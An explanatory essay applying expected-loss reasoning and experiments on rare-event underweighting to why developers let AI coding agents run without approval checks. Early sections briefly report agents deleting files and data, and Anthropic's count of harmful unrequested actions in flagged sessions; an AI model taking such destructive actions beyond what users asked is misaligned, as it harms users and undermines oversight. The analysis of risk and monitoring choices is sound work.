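# Why people knowingly buy systems that rarely but severely fail, and what this means for AI agents

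## The question, and what a careful buyer would do

A software developer who hands work to an AI agent has to decide how closely to watch it. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, towards a goal its user sets. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, or it can run with nearly all of these checks switched off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that a developer might want them off because frequent approval requests make it impossible to start a large task and walk away. A developer who does walk away knows that the agent could delete the data it is working on. News outlets have reported such cases, including in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes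 TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

The option that turns the checks off has the words "dangerously skip permissions" in its name. Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes* advises developers to use it only in isolated environments, such as a container (a sealed-off workspace on a computer), where the agent cannot damage the rest of the machine. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in this mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and presumably only some of them run in a container. Since August 2026 Anthropic has been making a middle option called "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The company says this lowers the risk for most users but does not eliminate it.

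A deletion of this kind is a rare severe failure, which means that it has a small probability per use but causes a loss far larger than the benefit of one use. Crashes in cars with driver assistance are also rare severe failures. Driver assistance steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver must supervise and remains responsible. People buy both products although they know, in some sense, that a disaster is possible.

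The reasons people buy these systems matter for safety because sellers respond to buyers. Lost sales, lower prices and damaged reputation push sellers to make products safer. This pressure, called market discipline, works only as far as buyers notice a danger and care about it. Buyers have little reason to care about third-party harm, which is loss that falls on people who neither bought nor used the system. Economists call this an externality.

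### The expected-loss rule

Judging whether a buyer is being careless requires a standard of care. Let B be the benefit of one use, p the probability of a severe failure during that use, and L the size of the loss. The expected loss is p × L, the average loss per use over a very large number of uses. A careful buyer uses the tool when

B > p × L + r

where r is a premium for risk aversion: the extra sum, above the expected loss, that the person would pay to be free of the gamble.

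B is the value of the result, plus the effort saved in getting it. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, calls the demand for agents "derived demand", because people want agents for the results they produce. There is some evidence of how large B is for coding agents. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers who adopted auto mode, developers who use it ship about 25% more pull requests (packages of proposed code changes). That comparison may overstate the benefit, because the most productive developers may also be the first to adopt auto mode.

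Suppose, for illustration, that running the agent unattended saves the developer $30 a session and that the agent destroys data once in 10,000 sessions. If recovery would cost $20,000, the expected loss is $2 a session, so the developer gains $28 on average and using the agent is sensible. If the agent can reach records whose loss would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $100 a session, and the developer loses $70 on average. The developer breaks even when the data loss would cost $300,000.

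A developer can sensibly leave an agent alone with a copy of the code but not with the company's customer database. The agent is equally reliable in both cases, but it can reach more in the second. Anthropic's advice about containers limits what the agent can reach, which reduces L without changing p.

Risk aversion changes these sums less than one might expect, unless the loss is close to everything the user has. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, under which losing half of one's wealth hurts a rich person as much as a poor one. On that assumption, a freelancer with $25,000 in savings would pay about $4 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $20,000. The expected loss is $2, so r is about $2, and $30 still easily covers the total. A business worth $1.05 million would pay about $320 to avoid the same chance of losing $1 million, which is more than three times the expected loss.

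People who approve an agent's every step still let mistakes through, so supervised use is seldom perfectly safe. Strictly, then, B and p should measure the extra benefit and extra risk of leaving the agent alone, compared with watching it.

### How small risks add up

A risk of 1 in 10,000 sounds negligible, but an agent's user takes it again and again. The chance of getting through one session safely is 1 − p. If sessions are independent and p stays constant, the chance of getting through n of them safely is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is

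1 − (1 − p)^n

This comes to about 9.5% for 1,000 sessions, which a developer running five a day would reach in 200 working days, and about 63% for 10,000 sessions.

The agent's benefits accumulate along with the risk, so accumulation alone does not make it a bad bargain. Over 1,000 sessions, the developer in the $20,000 example gains $30,000 in saved time against an expected loss of $2,000. But the developer should take backups more seriously as the risk accumulates. Accumulation also explains why a seller and a customer can see the same product so differently. If 1,000 developers each run 1,000 sessions, about 905 of them never see a failure, while the seller can expect to hear of about 100 failures.

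Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, did this arithmetic for American car travel in the 1970s. They put the chance of a fatal accident at 1 in 3.5 million per trip and the chance of a disabling injury at 1 in 100,000. Over fifty years of driving, or 40,000 trips, these become about 1% and 33%. They then showed one set of figures or the other to 79 volunteers, most of them students. About 10% of those who saw the single-trip risk thought it would change their use of seat belts, while 39% of those who saw the lifetime risk expected to wear belts more.

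A careful buyer would have given the same answer to both versions. The nuisance of buckling up also recurs 40,000 times, so if a belt is worth wearing over a lifetime, it is worth wearing today. The gap between the groups suggests that many people were not making this calculation. The evidence is not clean, because each set of figures came with a short argument, against belts in one case and for them in the other, and the volunteers only predicted what they would do. Later research points the same way. Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025) write in *Narrative visualizations* that people underestimate cumulative risks on average, although that average may combine many people who are far too low with others who are slightly too high.

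### Inferring accepted risk from wages and purchases

Economists often apply the expected-loss rule in reverse, estimating how much a danger matters to someone from the size of the known benefit they accept in return for it. The best-known product of this reasoning is the value of a statistical life, the sum that people would together pay for small reductions in risk that, on average, prevent one death. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) illustrates it with a person who would pay $1,000 to cut the yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand such people would together pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a page updated in March 2026, gives the current figure as $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

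Some of the underlying studies look at purchases, such as cars with better safety equipment, but most look at wages. Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, reviewed more than 60 studies of fatal risk from ten countries. Researchers in this tradition compare the pay of many workers, adjust for education, experience, industry and so on, and estimate how much more people earn in jobs with higher death rates. The theory behind the comparison starts from a worker who earns w and faces a probability p of injury. The worker's expected utility is

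Z = (1 − p)U(w) + pV(w)

where U is the utility of the wage to a healthy worker and V its utility to an injured one. If p rises, the wage must rise too, or the worker is worse off. The rate at which it must rise is

dw/dp = [U(w) − V(w)] / [(1 − p)U′(w) + pV′(w)]

The numerator is how much worse it is to be injured than healthy, and the denominator is the expected value of one more dollar. For a risk-neutral person who can lose only money, the expression reduces to L, which gives the expected-loss rule again.

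All of this depends on what workers believe. Viscusi and Aldy note that the ideal measure of risk would include the worker's own perception of it, but very few studies have collected that. Most use official accident rates instead, which is legitimate only if workers' beliefs roughly match them. The US Department of Transportation states this assumption openly. Even the official rates can mislead. One early dataset ranked acting among the most dangerous occupations because it counted every death among actors, whatever the cause. *Risk without reward* (2023) goes further and calls wage compensation for hazardous work a myth.

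The department based its number on an average of nine studies and excluded others, some because their results were implausibly high. This is a workable convention for comparing road-safety projects, but weak evidence that any particular worker weighed the danger and found the pay sufficient.

Agents raise the same difficulty. When the developer accepts a 1-in-10,000 risk to the data for $30, an observer can infer something about the developer's estimate of the risk multiplied by the loss, but nothing about either alone. If the developer believes the risk is 1 in 10,000, the choice implies that they value the data at less than $300,000. If they believe it is one in a million, the choice is consistent with any loss up to $30 million.

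### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

A tool that fails rarely but severely may be worth its risk. In that case, accurate figures would show that its benefit exceeds the expected loss to everyone affected plus a risk premium, and the user would still choose it after spending a day with the data.

Alternatively, the user may think p is lower than it is, or may never think about p at all. The user may also underweight the risk, which in psychology means choosing as if a rare event were less likely than it is, whatever probability the user would state if asked.

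The remaining possibility is that someone else bears the loss. Suppose the $1 million in the earlier example divides into $20,000 for the developer and $980,000 for customers whose records vanish. The developer's own expected loss is $2 a session and the benefit is $30, so it is rational for the developer to leave the agent running. Once the customers' losses are included, the expected cost of each session exceeds its benefit by $70. Shahidi and colleagues make the more general point that adopting agents can be rational for each user and still produce a poor result overall when there are externalities.

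These explanations predict different responses to two changes: better information, and a rule that makes the user pay for all the damage.

| Why the user accepts the risk | After accurate figures, put so that they sink in | After a rule that the user pays the whole loss |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is worth its risk | Carries on as before | Carries on as before |
| The user misjudges or neglects the risk | Uses it less, or takes more precautions | Changes little while the risk still seems negligible |
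| Someone else bears the loss | Carries on as before | Uses it less, or takes more precautions |

Outside a laboratory, researchers can rarely change one thing at a time, so they have to look for comparisons that come close to doing so. Developers who let an agent run unsupervised in a container but approve its steps on a live database are probably weighing how much they could lose. If contractors take risks with clients' data that they would not take with their own, the more likely reason is that the clients would bear the loss.

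A sudden drop in use after a much-publicised accident is harder to interpret. It could mean that people had neglected the risk until the news reminded them, or that they had reasonably raised their estimate of p. Nobody knows p precisely for a new kind of agent, so one well-documented failure is a good reason to raise the estimate. A drop is better evidence of neglect when the product is old and has a long accident record, because one more accident should then hardly change anyone's estimate.

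Selection also affects who uses any risky tool. People who overestimate the danger tend not to buy it, so people who think it is safe will be overrepresented among its users, and finding that users are optimistic does not show that the public is optimistic too.

### What "knowingly" can mean

In the weakest sense, a person takes a risk knowingly if they have read a warning about it. The first time a developer opens an interactive session in Claude Code's no-approval mode, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without checks. According to Anthropic, the program stores that acceptance and skips the dialog in later sessions, so a developer may be running a thousandth session after seeing the warning only once.

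A more demanding sense of "knowingly" requires the person to be able to state the probability of failure. For AI agents, this is hard even if the person looks it up. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 for harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for and that were at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. It found them in 6.3% of sessions in which users approved actions by hand and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the company's safety systems had already flagged all the sessions in the sample, so neither percentage is the chance of such harm in an ordinary session.

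People can also know a risk from experience. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* gives the example of a physician who has administered a vaccine many times and a patient who has never had it. The physician has ample experience of the vaccine causing harm and of it causing none, while the patient has no experience of either.

In the strictest sense, knowing about the risk means acting on it, by keeping backups, confining the agent to a container, or paying less for a tool that fails more often. Only this sense satisfies the expected-loss rule, and buyers can know about the risk in the other senses without acting on it. When Slovic and colleagues wrote about seat belts, most people already knew that belts prevented deaths and injuries, but only a small percentage of motorists wore them.

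## How trouble-free use teaches people to ignore a rare failure

A motorist who drives without a seat belt and arrives safely has saved a little effort and seen no sign of danger. After a few hundred such trips, the belt can seem pointless even to someone who knows the accident statistics. Psychologists distinguish decisions from experience, which people base on outcomes they have encountered, from decisions from description, which they base on stated outcomes and probabilities. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) note in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* that people usually have to decide from experience whether to back up a computer's hard drive, because they have no summary of the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

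People often choose differently between the same two gambles depending on how they learned the odds, a difference researchers call the description-experience gap. Those who read the odds tend to choose as if the rare outcome were more likely than it is, while those who learn from outcomes tend to give that outcome too little weight. The first tendency is central to prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice.

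### Learning the odds by pressing buttons

Barron and Erev demonstrated the gap in 2003 with two unmarked buttons on a computer screen. Each press produced a random gain or loss. Participants were not told the odds and could learn about them only from the results of their 200 or 400 presses. In one version, one button always gave 3 points, while the other gave 4 points on 80% of presses and nothing on the rest. Participants chose the riskier button 63% of the time. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same gamble in words in 1979, only 20% of people chose it.

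The version closest to an agent user's position involved losses. Participants always lost 3 points when they pressed one button. With the other, they usually lost nothing but lost 32 points on a tenth of presses, which made it slightly worse on average. In *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, Barron and Yechiam (2009) found that participants still pressed the risky button 60% of the time. When the losses were changed to gains, so that the risky button offered a 10% chance of winning 32 points, they pressed it only 28% of the time.

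Another pair of gambles counts against the explanation that people are simply readier to gamble with losses than with gains. Given a choice between 9 points for sure and a 90% chance of 10, participants gambled on 56% of presses when the points were gains and on only 37% when they were losses. Underweighting of the rare outcome fits all four results. *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"* (Blavatskyy, 2003) describes a cruder rule that also fits them, choosing whichever button is more likely to beat the other on a given press. For one pair of gambles this rule predicts indifference, and the 48 participants split their choices 49% to 51%. Someone following the rule would ignore the size of the rare loss.

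Unlike Kahneman and Tversky's participants, Barron and Erev's learned from outcomes and chose hundreds of times. Hertwig and colleagues isolated the effect of learning from outcomes. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa a set of gambles worth 2 cents a point. Half the students read the odds. The other half pressed buttons to see sample outcomes, as often as they liked and with nothing at stake, and then made a single choice for real money. Twenty-five students in each condition faced each gamble. The table shows the share who chose the option that looks better if you ignore the rare outcome.

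| The choice | Rare outcome | Better option if the rare outcome never happens | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for sure, or an 80% chance of 4 | Winning nothing (20%) | 80% chance of 4 | 36% | 88% |
| 25% chance of 3, or a 20% chance of 4 | Winning 4 (20%) | 25% chance of 3 | 36% | 56% |
| Sure loss of 3, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 (10%) | 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
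| Sure loss of 3, or an 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing (20%) | Sure loss of 3 | 28% | 56% |
| 3 for sure, or a 10% chance of 32 | Winning 32 (10%) | 3 for sure | 52% | 80% |
| 25% chance of 3, or a 2.5% chance of 32 | Winning 32 (2.5%) | 25% chance of 3 | 36% | 88% |

The share rose in all six gambles, by 36 percentage points on average, and only the increase in the second row was small enough to be due to chance. These students made just one real choice per gamble, so repeating the choice cannot have caused the gap.

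The students' small samples explain much of this. The median student pressed the two buttons 15 times in total before deciding. Of the 25 students whose gamble had a 10% chance of winning 32 points, 18 never saw that win while sampling. Across all the gambles, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its probability. When the rare outcome was bad, 92% of the students who had seen it less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 50% of the other students.

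### The small-sample account

Suppose that a person deciding whether to use a tool recalls k past outcomes at random and picks the option with the better average among them. If a failure has probability p, each recalled outcome is free of it with probability 1 − p, and all k are free of it with probability

(1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05 and k = 5, this is 0.95^5, or about 77%. The same formula gives the chance of getting through k sessions safely. Here, though, k counts only the outcomes that come to mind, so the formula can apply to someone who has lived through several failures and isn't thinking of them.

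Erev reports an experiment similar to this example in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*. Participants chose 25 times between a sure loss of 1 shekel and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. Both options cost the same on average. Participants could read these odds throughout, but saw no results until the sixth round. They took the gamble 49% of the time before seeing any results, and 65% of the time after five rounds of results.

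The small-sample account predicts this reversal. If a person recalls five outcomes and none is the big loss, the average is zero, which is better than losing 1, so the person gambles. If one of the five is the big loss, the average is a loss of 4, so the person accepts the loss of 1 instead. The big loss is missing from 77% of such samples, so the account predicts gambling 77% of the time. Participants gambled less often than that, perhaps because they had also read the odds.

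If the rare loss were 200 shekels instead of 20, the expected loss would be ten times as large, but 77% of samples of five would still miss it. A person who relies on a few recalled outcomes gives the benefit B in the expected-loss rule its full weight, because every recalled use includes it, but usually leaves out the loss L. When a failure does come to mind, the same person overreacts, treating a 1-in-20 event as if it happened one time in five.

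Erev also gives the condition under which most samples miss the failure:

k < log(0.5) / log(1 − p)

When a failure occurs 1 time in 20, a sample of up to 13 outcomes is more likely than not to contain no failures. For an agent that destroys data once in 10,000 sessions, the same is true of samples of up to 6,931 sessions. A developer running five sessions a day would need almost 1,400 working days to accumulate that many, or more than five years at about 250 a year, and would then have to remember them all.

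Relying on a small sample does not always lead to a bad decision. In the earlier example, the agent saves $30 a session and could destroy $20,000 worth of data. A developer who considers only the last five sessions will let it run unsupervised, and so will one who multiplies p by L. If the agent can reach records worth $1 million, the second developer will start supervising it, but the first will not, because the last five sessions went just as well.

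### Overestimating a danger while choosing it anyway

A person who keeps pressing a risky button may not have noticed how often it loses. To test this in their first study, Barron and Yechiam had 24 Technion students choose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20, which again had the same average loss. After every choice, the students saw the results of both buttons. They all saw the same sequence, with exactly 15 large losses. From round 51 onwards, they also estimated the chance of a large loss from the risky button in the next round.

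Their estimates averaged 27%, compared with the roughly 16% they had observed. Yet they chose the risky button in 80% of those rounds. At a 27% chance, they would lose 5.4 points on average by pressing it, so their own estimates implied that they should have accepted the 3-point loss instead. Of the 24 students, 15 both overestimated the chance of the loss and chose as if it were less likely than it was, and none did the reverse. The mismatch in the averages therefore doesn't arise only because some students overestimated the risk while others took it.

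The pattern held in a longer version with 40 students and 400 rounds, where half of the students showed both tendencies. It also held when the rare outcome was a prize. Twenty students chose between a sure 2.7 points and a 15% chance of 18 points. They estimated the chance of the prize at 21%, but chose the gamble in only 23% of the rounds in which they gave estimates, and all of them showed both tendencies. Fear of losses therefore cannot fully explain the inflated estimates.

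After a loss, people also acted more cautiously even though they thought another loss was less likely. In the first study, the share of risky choices fell from 77% after a harmless round to 56% after a large loss, while the students' estimates of the chance of another loss fell from 28% to 18%. Barron and Yechiam found a similar pattern in 2002, when they questioned 85 Israeli students about a period in which suicide bombers had struck on 71 of 700 days. Students asked about their behaviour said they were more cautious the day after a fatal attack than after a quiet day. Others, asked about the odds, said another attack was less likely after a fatal attack, although the records suggest it was more likely.

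In *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019) repeated the button experiment with larger groups and found the same combination, but they doubt that people were contradicting themselves. Most participants seemed to think that the losses followed a pattern. Their estimates were low just after a loss and rose as harmless rounds went by, and 83% of participants took the risk less often when they had just given a higher estimate. If someone believes they can tell when a loss is due, it makes sense for them to press the risky button in the other rounds. Szollosi and colleagues argue that the same belief inflated the average estimates, because estimates that swing up and down can go further above the true 15% than below it. When asked afterwards how many losses they had seen, participants recalled about 15 on average, while the true number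 was 18.

The participants knew the risk in the more demanding sense discussed above, because they could state it, though many overstated it. They still did not act on their estimates. If Szollosi and colleagues are right, a developer could give a fair estimate of how often agents destroy data and still begin each session believing that this one will be fine. A high level of stated concern, which surveys of agent users also record, is therefore weak evidence that people are taking precautions. It is still some evidence, because students in Barron and Yechiam's 400-round study who gave higher estimates took the risk less often, with a correlation of −0.48.

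### Information for people who already have experience

Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015), in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, found that trying to correct people's neglect of rare failures by showing them more outcomes than they could meet on their own can make the neglect worse. Their participants chose 200 times between buttons in two areas of a screen, each with 130 buttons. A button in the safe area nearly always cost 2 pence. A button in the risky area usually cost 1 penny but had a 1-in-200 chance of costing £2. The odds stayed on the screen throughout, and the average cost was about the same in both areas.

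Some participants also saw a summary every second round of what all 130 buttons in each area had just produced. They took more risk than participants without summaries. In a smaller version where people could press any button at any time, they chose the risky area 52% of the time without summaries and 77% with them. Showing people the result of one random button from each area raised the share to 81%.

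One reason is that, at a failure rate of 1 in 200, about half of all summaries of 130 buttons contain no failures. Most of the rest show that one button lost £2 while 129 did better than the safe area. Participants who saw such a summary became only slightly more cautious, and two or more failures had no more effect than one. Yechiam and colleagues conclude that people respond to how often an option gives the better result.

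The researchers also tried a version in which the rare loss was 300 cents instead of 200, which made the risky area about 25% worse on average. Summaries still made people more likely to choose it, although the effect was statistically reliable only when the researchers combined this experiment with another. If this effect carries over to AI agents, a display showing thousands of completed tasks and one deleted database might lead the user to supervise less.

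A warning can also have less effect when it comes after safe experience. In *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008), people chose 100 times between 10 cents for sure and a button that paid 13 cents but carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. One group read a warning about the loss at the start. The other read it after 50 rounds and was told it had been true all along. In one study, both groups had seen identical, harmless results by that point. Over the remaining 50 rounds, the people warned late took the risk 80% of the time, compared with 53% for those warned early. When the researchers held back any losses until the end of the session, the figures were 71% and 46%.

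The risky button paid more on average, so pressing it was not a mistake in itself. But a careful chooser with the same information would have behaved the same way regardless of when the warning came. People's tendency to repeat what they had been doing explains part of the difference. Barron and colleagues attribute the larger part to the warning itself influencing people more when it came first.

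They point to a similar pattern with cisapride, a stomach drug. After the US Food and Drug Administration gave it the agency's strongest warning in 1995, use fell by 17% among first-time patients but rose by 2% among repeat users. The repeat users may have had good reason to continue, because they had learned that they tolerated the drug. Past safety is much weaker evidence when a failure strikes at random. Claude Code shows its dialog about no-approval mode before a developer's first session in that mode, when a warning should work best. But news of a newly discovered danger has to reach developers who have already had hundreds of good sessions.

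### The detachable car radios

Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021), in *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*, describe a shift from caution to neglect outside the laboratory. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for a radio with a detachable front panel, which they could take with them to make the radio less attractive to thieves. After two weeks, most owners had stopped detaching it.

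When they bought their radios, these people cared enough about theft to pay for protection against it. They may have stopped detaching the panel because it was more of a nuisance than they expected, which would be reasonable. But they could learn almost nothing about the risk of theft in two weeks. If thieves took 5% of radios a year, about 99.8% of owners would keep theirs through any given two weeks. A driver who concludes from those two weeks that the precaution is unnecessary is making the small-sample error.

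The case also complicates the idea that buyers reward safety. A manufacturer could have correctly concluded from its sales that customers wanted protection from theft when they bought, but the sales figures would not have shown that most of the panels stayed in the cars. An AI company that sells backups, logs or approval controls could also find that customers pay for these features and then don't use them.

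### The dispute over causes

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig published a meta-analysis of this research in 2018. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020) say in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap* that it strengthened the case that the gap exists, but that the gap's size ranged from very small to very large across studies. A few experiments have found the reverse, with people giving rare events more weight after experience than after description.

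One explanation is sampling error. People who press a button a few times will usually see too few rare outcomes, and may then respond sensibly to what they saw. Fox and Hadar (2006) reanalysed the data of Hertwig and colleagues and reached the conclusion in their title, *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*. On this view, experience changes what people know but not how they weigh it. *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* raises a related objection, that the usual experiments vary what participants know as well as how they learn it.

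Cubitt and colleagues tried to isolate the causes with 198 participants, who valued gambles based on decks of coloured cards. One group read the percentages, while the others turned over cards. The researchers varied whether people saw the whole deck of 40 or only 18 cards to test for sampling error, whether they knew they had seen the whole deck to test for dislike of unknown odds, and whether a record of the cards stayed on the screen to test for poor memory. They also compared a full record of the deck with the written percentages to test whether the format mattered. Only sampling error produced a clear gap by itself, when people saw too few rare cards. When people saw the rare cards in their true proportion, they generally gave them too much weight, as people do with written odds. There were signs that the other causes together produced a smaller gap.

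But sampling error cannot explain the result of Barron and Yechiam's first study, because every student saw 15 large losses in 100 rounds. The studies most likely disagree because their tasks differ. Cubitt and colleagues' participants turned over their cards first and then valued the gamble, while Barron and Yechiam's made a paid choice in every round and immediately saw the result. Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020) draw the same distinction in *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*. They read the 2018 meta-analysis as showing that people who sample first and decide once act as if they weigh everything they saw equally. In repeated decisions, people act as if they rely on only part of their experience. Using an agent every day is much more like making repeated decisions.

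Researchers also disagree about which past experiences people rely on. Hertwig and colleagues suggested that people give more weight to recent outcomes, so a rare failure would influence them less as time passes. But Erev describes experiments in which the response to a rare outcome was weakest three rounds later and strongest 11 to 16 rounds later. Simple forgetting would not produce that pattern. It fits better with the idea that people search their memory for situations similar to the present one, including the run of results that led up to it. Very few past situations resemble the moment just after a disaster, so people then have few relevant memories to draw on.

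If a tool fails once in 10,000 sessions, sampling error is enough to explain why most users neglect the risk. They are likely to get through 1,000 sessions without a failure, so they would have seen no failure to underweight. The dispute matters more for the minority who have seen one, and for anyone hoping to correct the neglect with data. If sampling error were the only cause, showing people the full record should end the neglect, but the experiments with summaries suggest that it may not.

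### Why heavy penalties can backfire

If people choose what works best most of the time, a designer can try to make the safer behaviour work best most of the time. Plonsky and colleagues tested this in a 60-round game for groups of four, with all the odds stated. A reckless choice earned 1 point but carried a 2% chance of losing 60. A responsible choice earned nothing and was safe as long as nobody else was reckless. Players chose recklessly 91% of the time. Because being responsible no longer protects a player once anyone else is reckless, this is not clear evidence that players underweighted the rare loss.

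The researchers then added an option that usually earned 2 points but lost 19 points a tenth of the time. It was riskier than the responsible choice and worse on average, but players chose it 62% of the time, and reckless choices fell to 16%. Plonsky and colleagues also report that, in a trial in nursing homes during the COVID-19 pandemic, employees' use of a contact-tracing app more than tripled once the app also saved them a little time each day.

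Designers can also put a small, certain cost on risky behaviour. The chime that sounds in a car until the driver buckles up is a familiar example. Yakobi and colleagues looked at what happens when people can escape such a cost by doing something more dangerous. Their 85 online participants chose 100 times among three options in each of three conditions, seeing the results of all three options every time:

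- The safe option paid 3 points a little under half the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1.35.
- The moderate-risk option usually paid 2 points but had a 3% chance of an "accident" costing 20, for an average of 1.34.
- The high-risk option usually paid 1.5 points and had a 6% chance of the same accident, for an average of 0.21.

The researchers then deducted a penalty from the usual payment of the moderate-risk option only.

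| Penalty | Chose safe | Chose moderate risk | Chose high risk | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 50% | 7% | 1.9% |
| 0.4 points | 58% | 36% | 6% | 1.4% |
| 0.8 points | 63% | 14% | 23% | 1.8% |

The moderate penalty moved people to the safe option and cut accidents by about a quarter. The heavy penalty moved even more people away from the moderate-risk option, but many of them chose the high-risk option instead, and the accident rate returned almost to its original level.

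With a penalty of 0.4, the moderate-risk option usually yields 1.6 points, compared with 1.5 for the high-risk option. With a penalty of 0.8, it usually yields 1.2, and the high-risk option beats it in 94% of rounds. Anyone who averaged all their past results would soon see that the high-risk option was much the worst of the three. In a simulation of such people, the larger penalty reduced the accident rate to 0.6%. But people who recall only some of their results will often recall no accidents, so the high-risk option looks better to them than the penalized one. Yakobi and colleagues found that their data fit best if people relied on about 13 to 24 past outcomes on average, which is more than earlier research had suggested but still few enough to miss many accidents.

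Experience weakened the effect in this experiment but did not reliably remove it. A second experiment had 161 participants and a safe option that gave a fixed number of points. Raising the penalty from moderate to heavy increased the accident rate over the last 75 rounds from 2.5% to 3.6% when the safe option gave 0.6 points, and from 1.9% to 2.3% when it gave 1.35.

Claude Code's settings have a similar structure, with auto mode as the middle option between approving actions by hand and running without checks. If Anthropic made auto mode stricter, so that it often blocked harmless actions, each interruption would work like a penalty on that option. Some developers would go back to approving actions by hand. Others would now get a smoother session almost every time by running without checks, and in a few weeks of doing so they would probably not see a severe failure that auto mode would have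 prevented.

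## How people respond when the small probability is stated

An AI company could publish how often its agent destroys data, so that developers would not have to find out from their own sessions. The button experiments suggest that this would make developers more careful, perhaps more than the risk deserves, because people who read the odds of a rare outcome tend to choose as if it were more likely than it is. Evidence from flood insurance suggests that publishing the risk might not have this effect. American homeowners can look up their house on an official flood map and buy cover through a government programme, yet *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports that only 17% of the residents most affected by Hurricane Harvey had flood insurance.

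### The weighting function

Prospect theory describes the extra caution with a formula. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) replaced the probability p of an outcome with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

If g is 1, the weight equals the probability, as in the expected-loss rule. If g is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. To estimate g, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts, then inferred the sum each student considered equivalent to each gamble. The median g for losses was 0.69.

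Take a loss with a probability of 0.001. Then p^g is about 0.00851 and (1 − p)^g is about 0.99931. Their sum, 1.00782, raised to the power 1/0.69 is about 1.0114. Dividing 0.00851 by 1.0114 gives a weight of about 0.0084, so the person chooses roughly as if the loss had a 1-in-120 chance of happening. The exaggeration grows as the loss gets rarer:

| Stated probability of the loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
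|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.454 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0.170 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 0.040 | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.0084 | 8.4 |
| 0.01% | 0.0017 | 17 |

The last row matches the developer whose agent saves $30 a session and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying data worth $20,000. Tversky and Kahneman also estimated that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and that each further dollar gained or lost matters slightly less than the one before. On those estimates, the developer would let the agent work alone only if it saved about $37 a session. Publishing the failure rate would then discourage the developer from doing so, even though the $30 saving far exceeds the expected loss of $2.

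This calculation applies the formula far outside the range that the evidence supports. Tversky and Kahneman say it approximates their data well for probabilities between 5% and 95%. At 1%, the median student would have paid $3 to avoid a possible loss of $200 and $14 to avoid one of $400, while Tversky and Kahneman's estimates imply about $5 and $10. All these sums exceed the expected losses of $2 and $4. But the students received a flat fee and could not lose anything. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that very small probabilities "can be either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether".

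Risk may also explain less of this overweighting than the theory implies. In a more recent experiment, participants valued payments that involved no risk but required the same arithmetic as a gamble. They made nearly the same errors as with gambles, which suggests that people overweight small probabilities partly because the arithmetic is hard.

### Treating a small probability as zero

The rival account holds that people ignore a danger altogether if its probability falls below some threshold. It grew out of experiments that Slovic and four co-authors reported in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977). In the most elaborate of them, participants spent five hours managing a simulated farm, and their results determined their pay. They could insure against five natural hazards. Each policy cost $500 and each hazard had an expected loss of $495, but some hazards were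 rare and ruinous while others were common and mild. Slovic and colleagues reprinted the results in their seat-belt paper:

| Probability of the hazard | Loss | Participants who insured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $247,500 | 33% |
| 1% | $49,500 | 45% |
| 5% | $9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | $4,950 | 49% |
| 25% | $1,980 | 73% |

The largest loss would have cost a player the farm. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates imply that a player would pay up to about $1,860 to insure against it, but only about $490 to insure against the smallest loss. The players instead preferred to insure against the smallest loss.

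Slovic and his colleagues considered two explanations. One is that each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so a single huge loss seems less bad than many small ones with the same total. But Tversky and Kahneman's estimates already include a mild version of this effect, and they still predict the wrong pattern. The other explanation is that people treat probabilities below some threshold as zero, so the size of the loss no longer matters. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that frightening descriptions of car accidents will not persuade people to wear seat belts unless they also make an accident seem more likely.

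People have a sensible reason to use a threshold. Kunreuther and Slovic (1977) write in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* that people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and could not live productively if they worried about every remote danger. They also found that people think of insurance as an investment. A policy against a likely loss often pays something back, while one against a rare disaster usually seems like wasted money.

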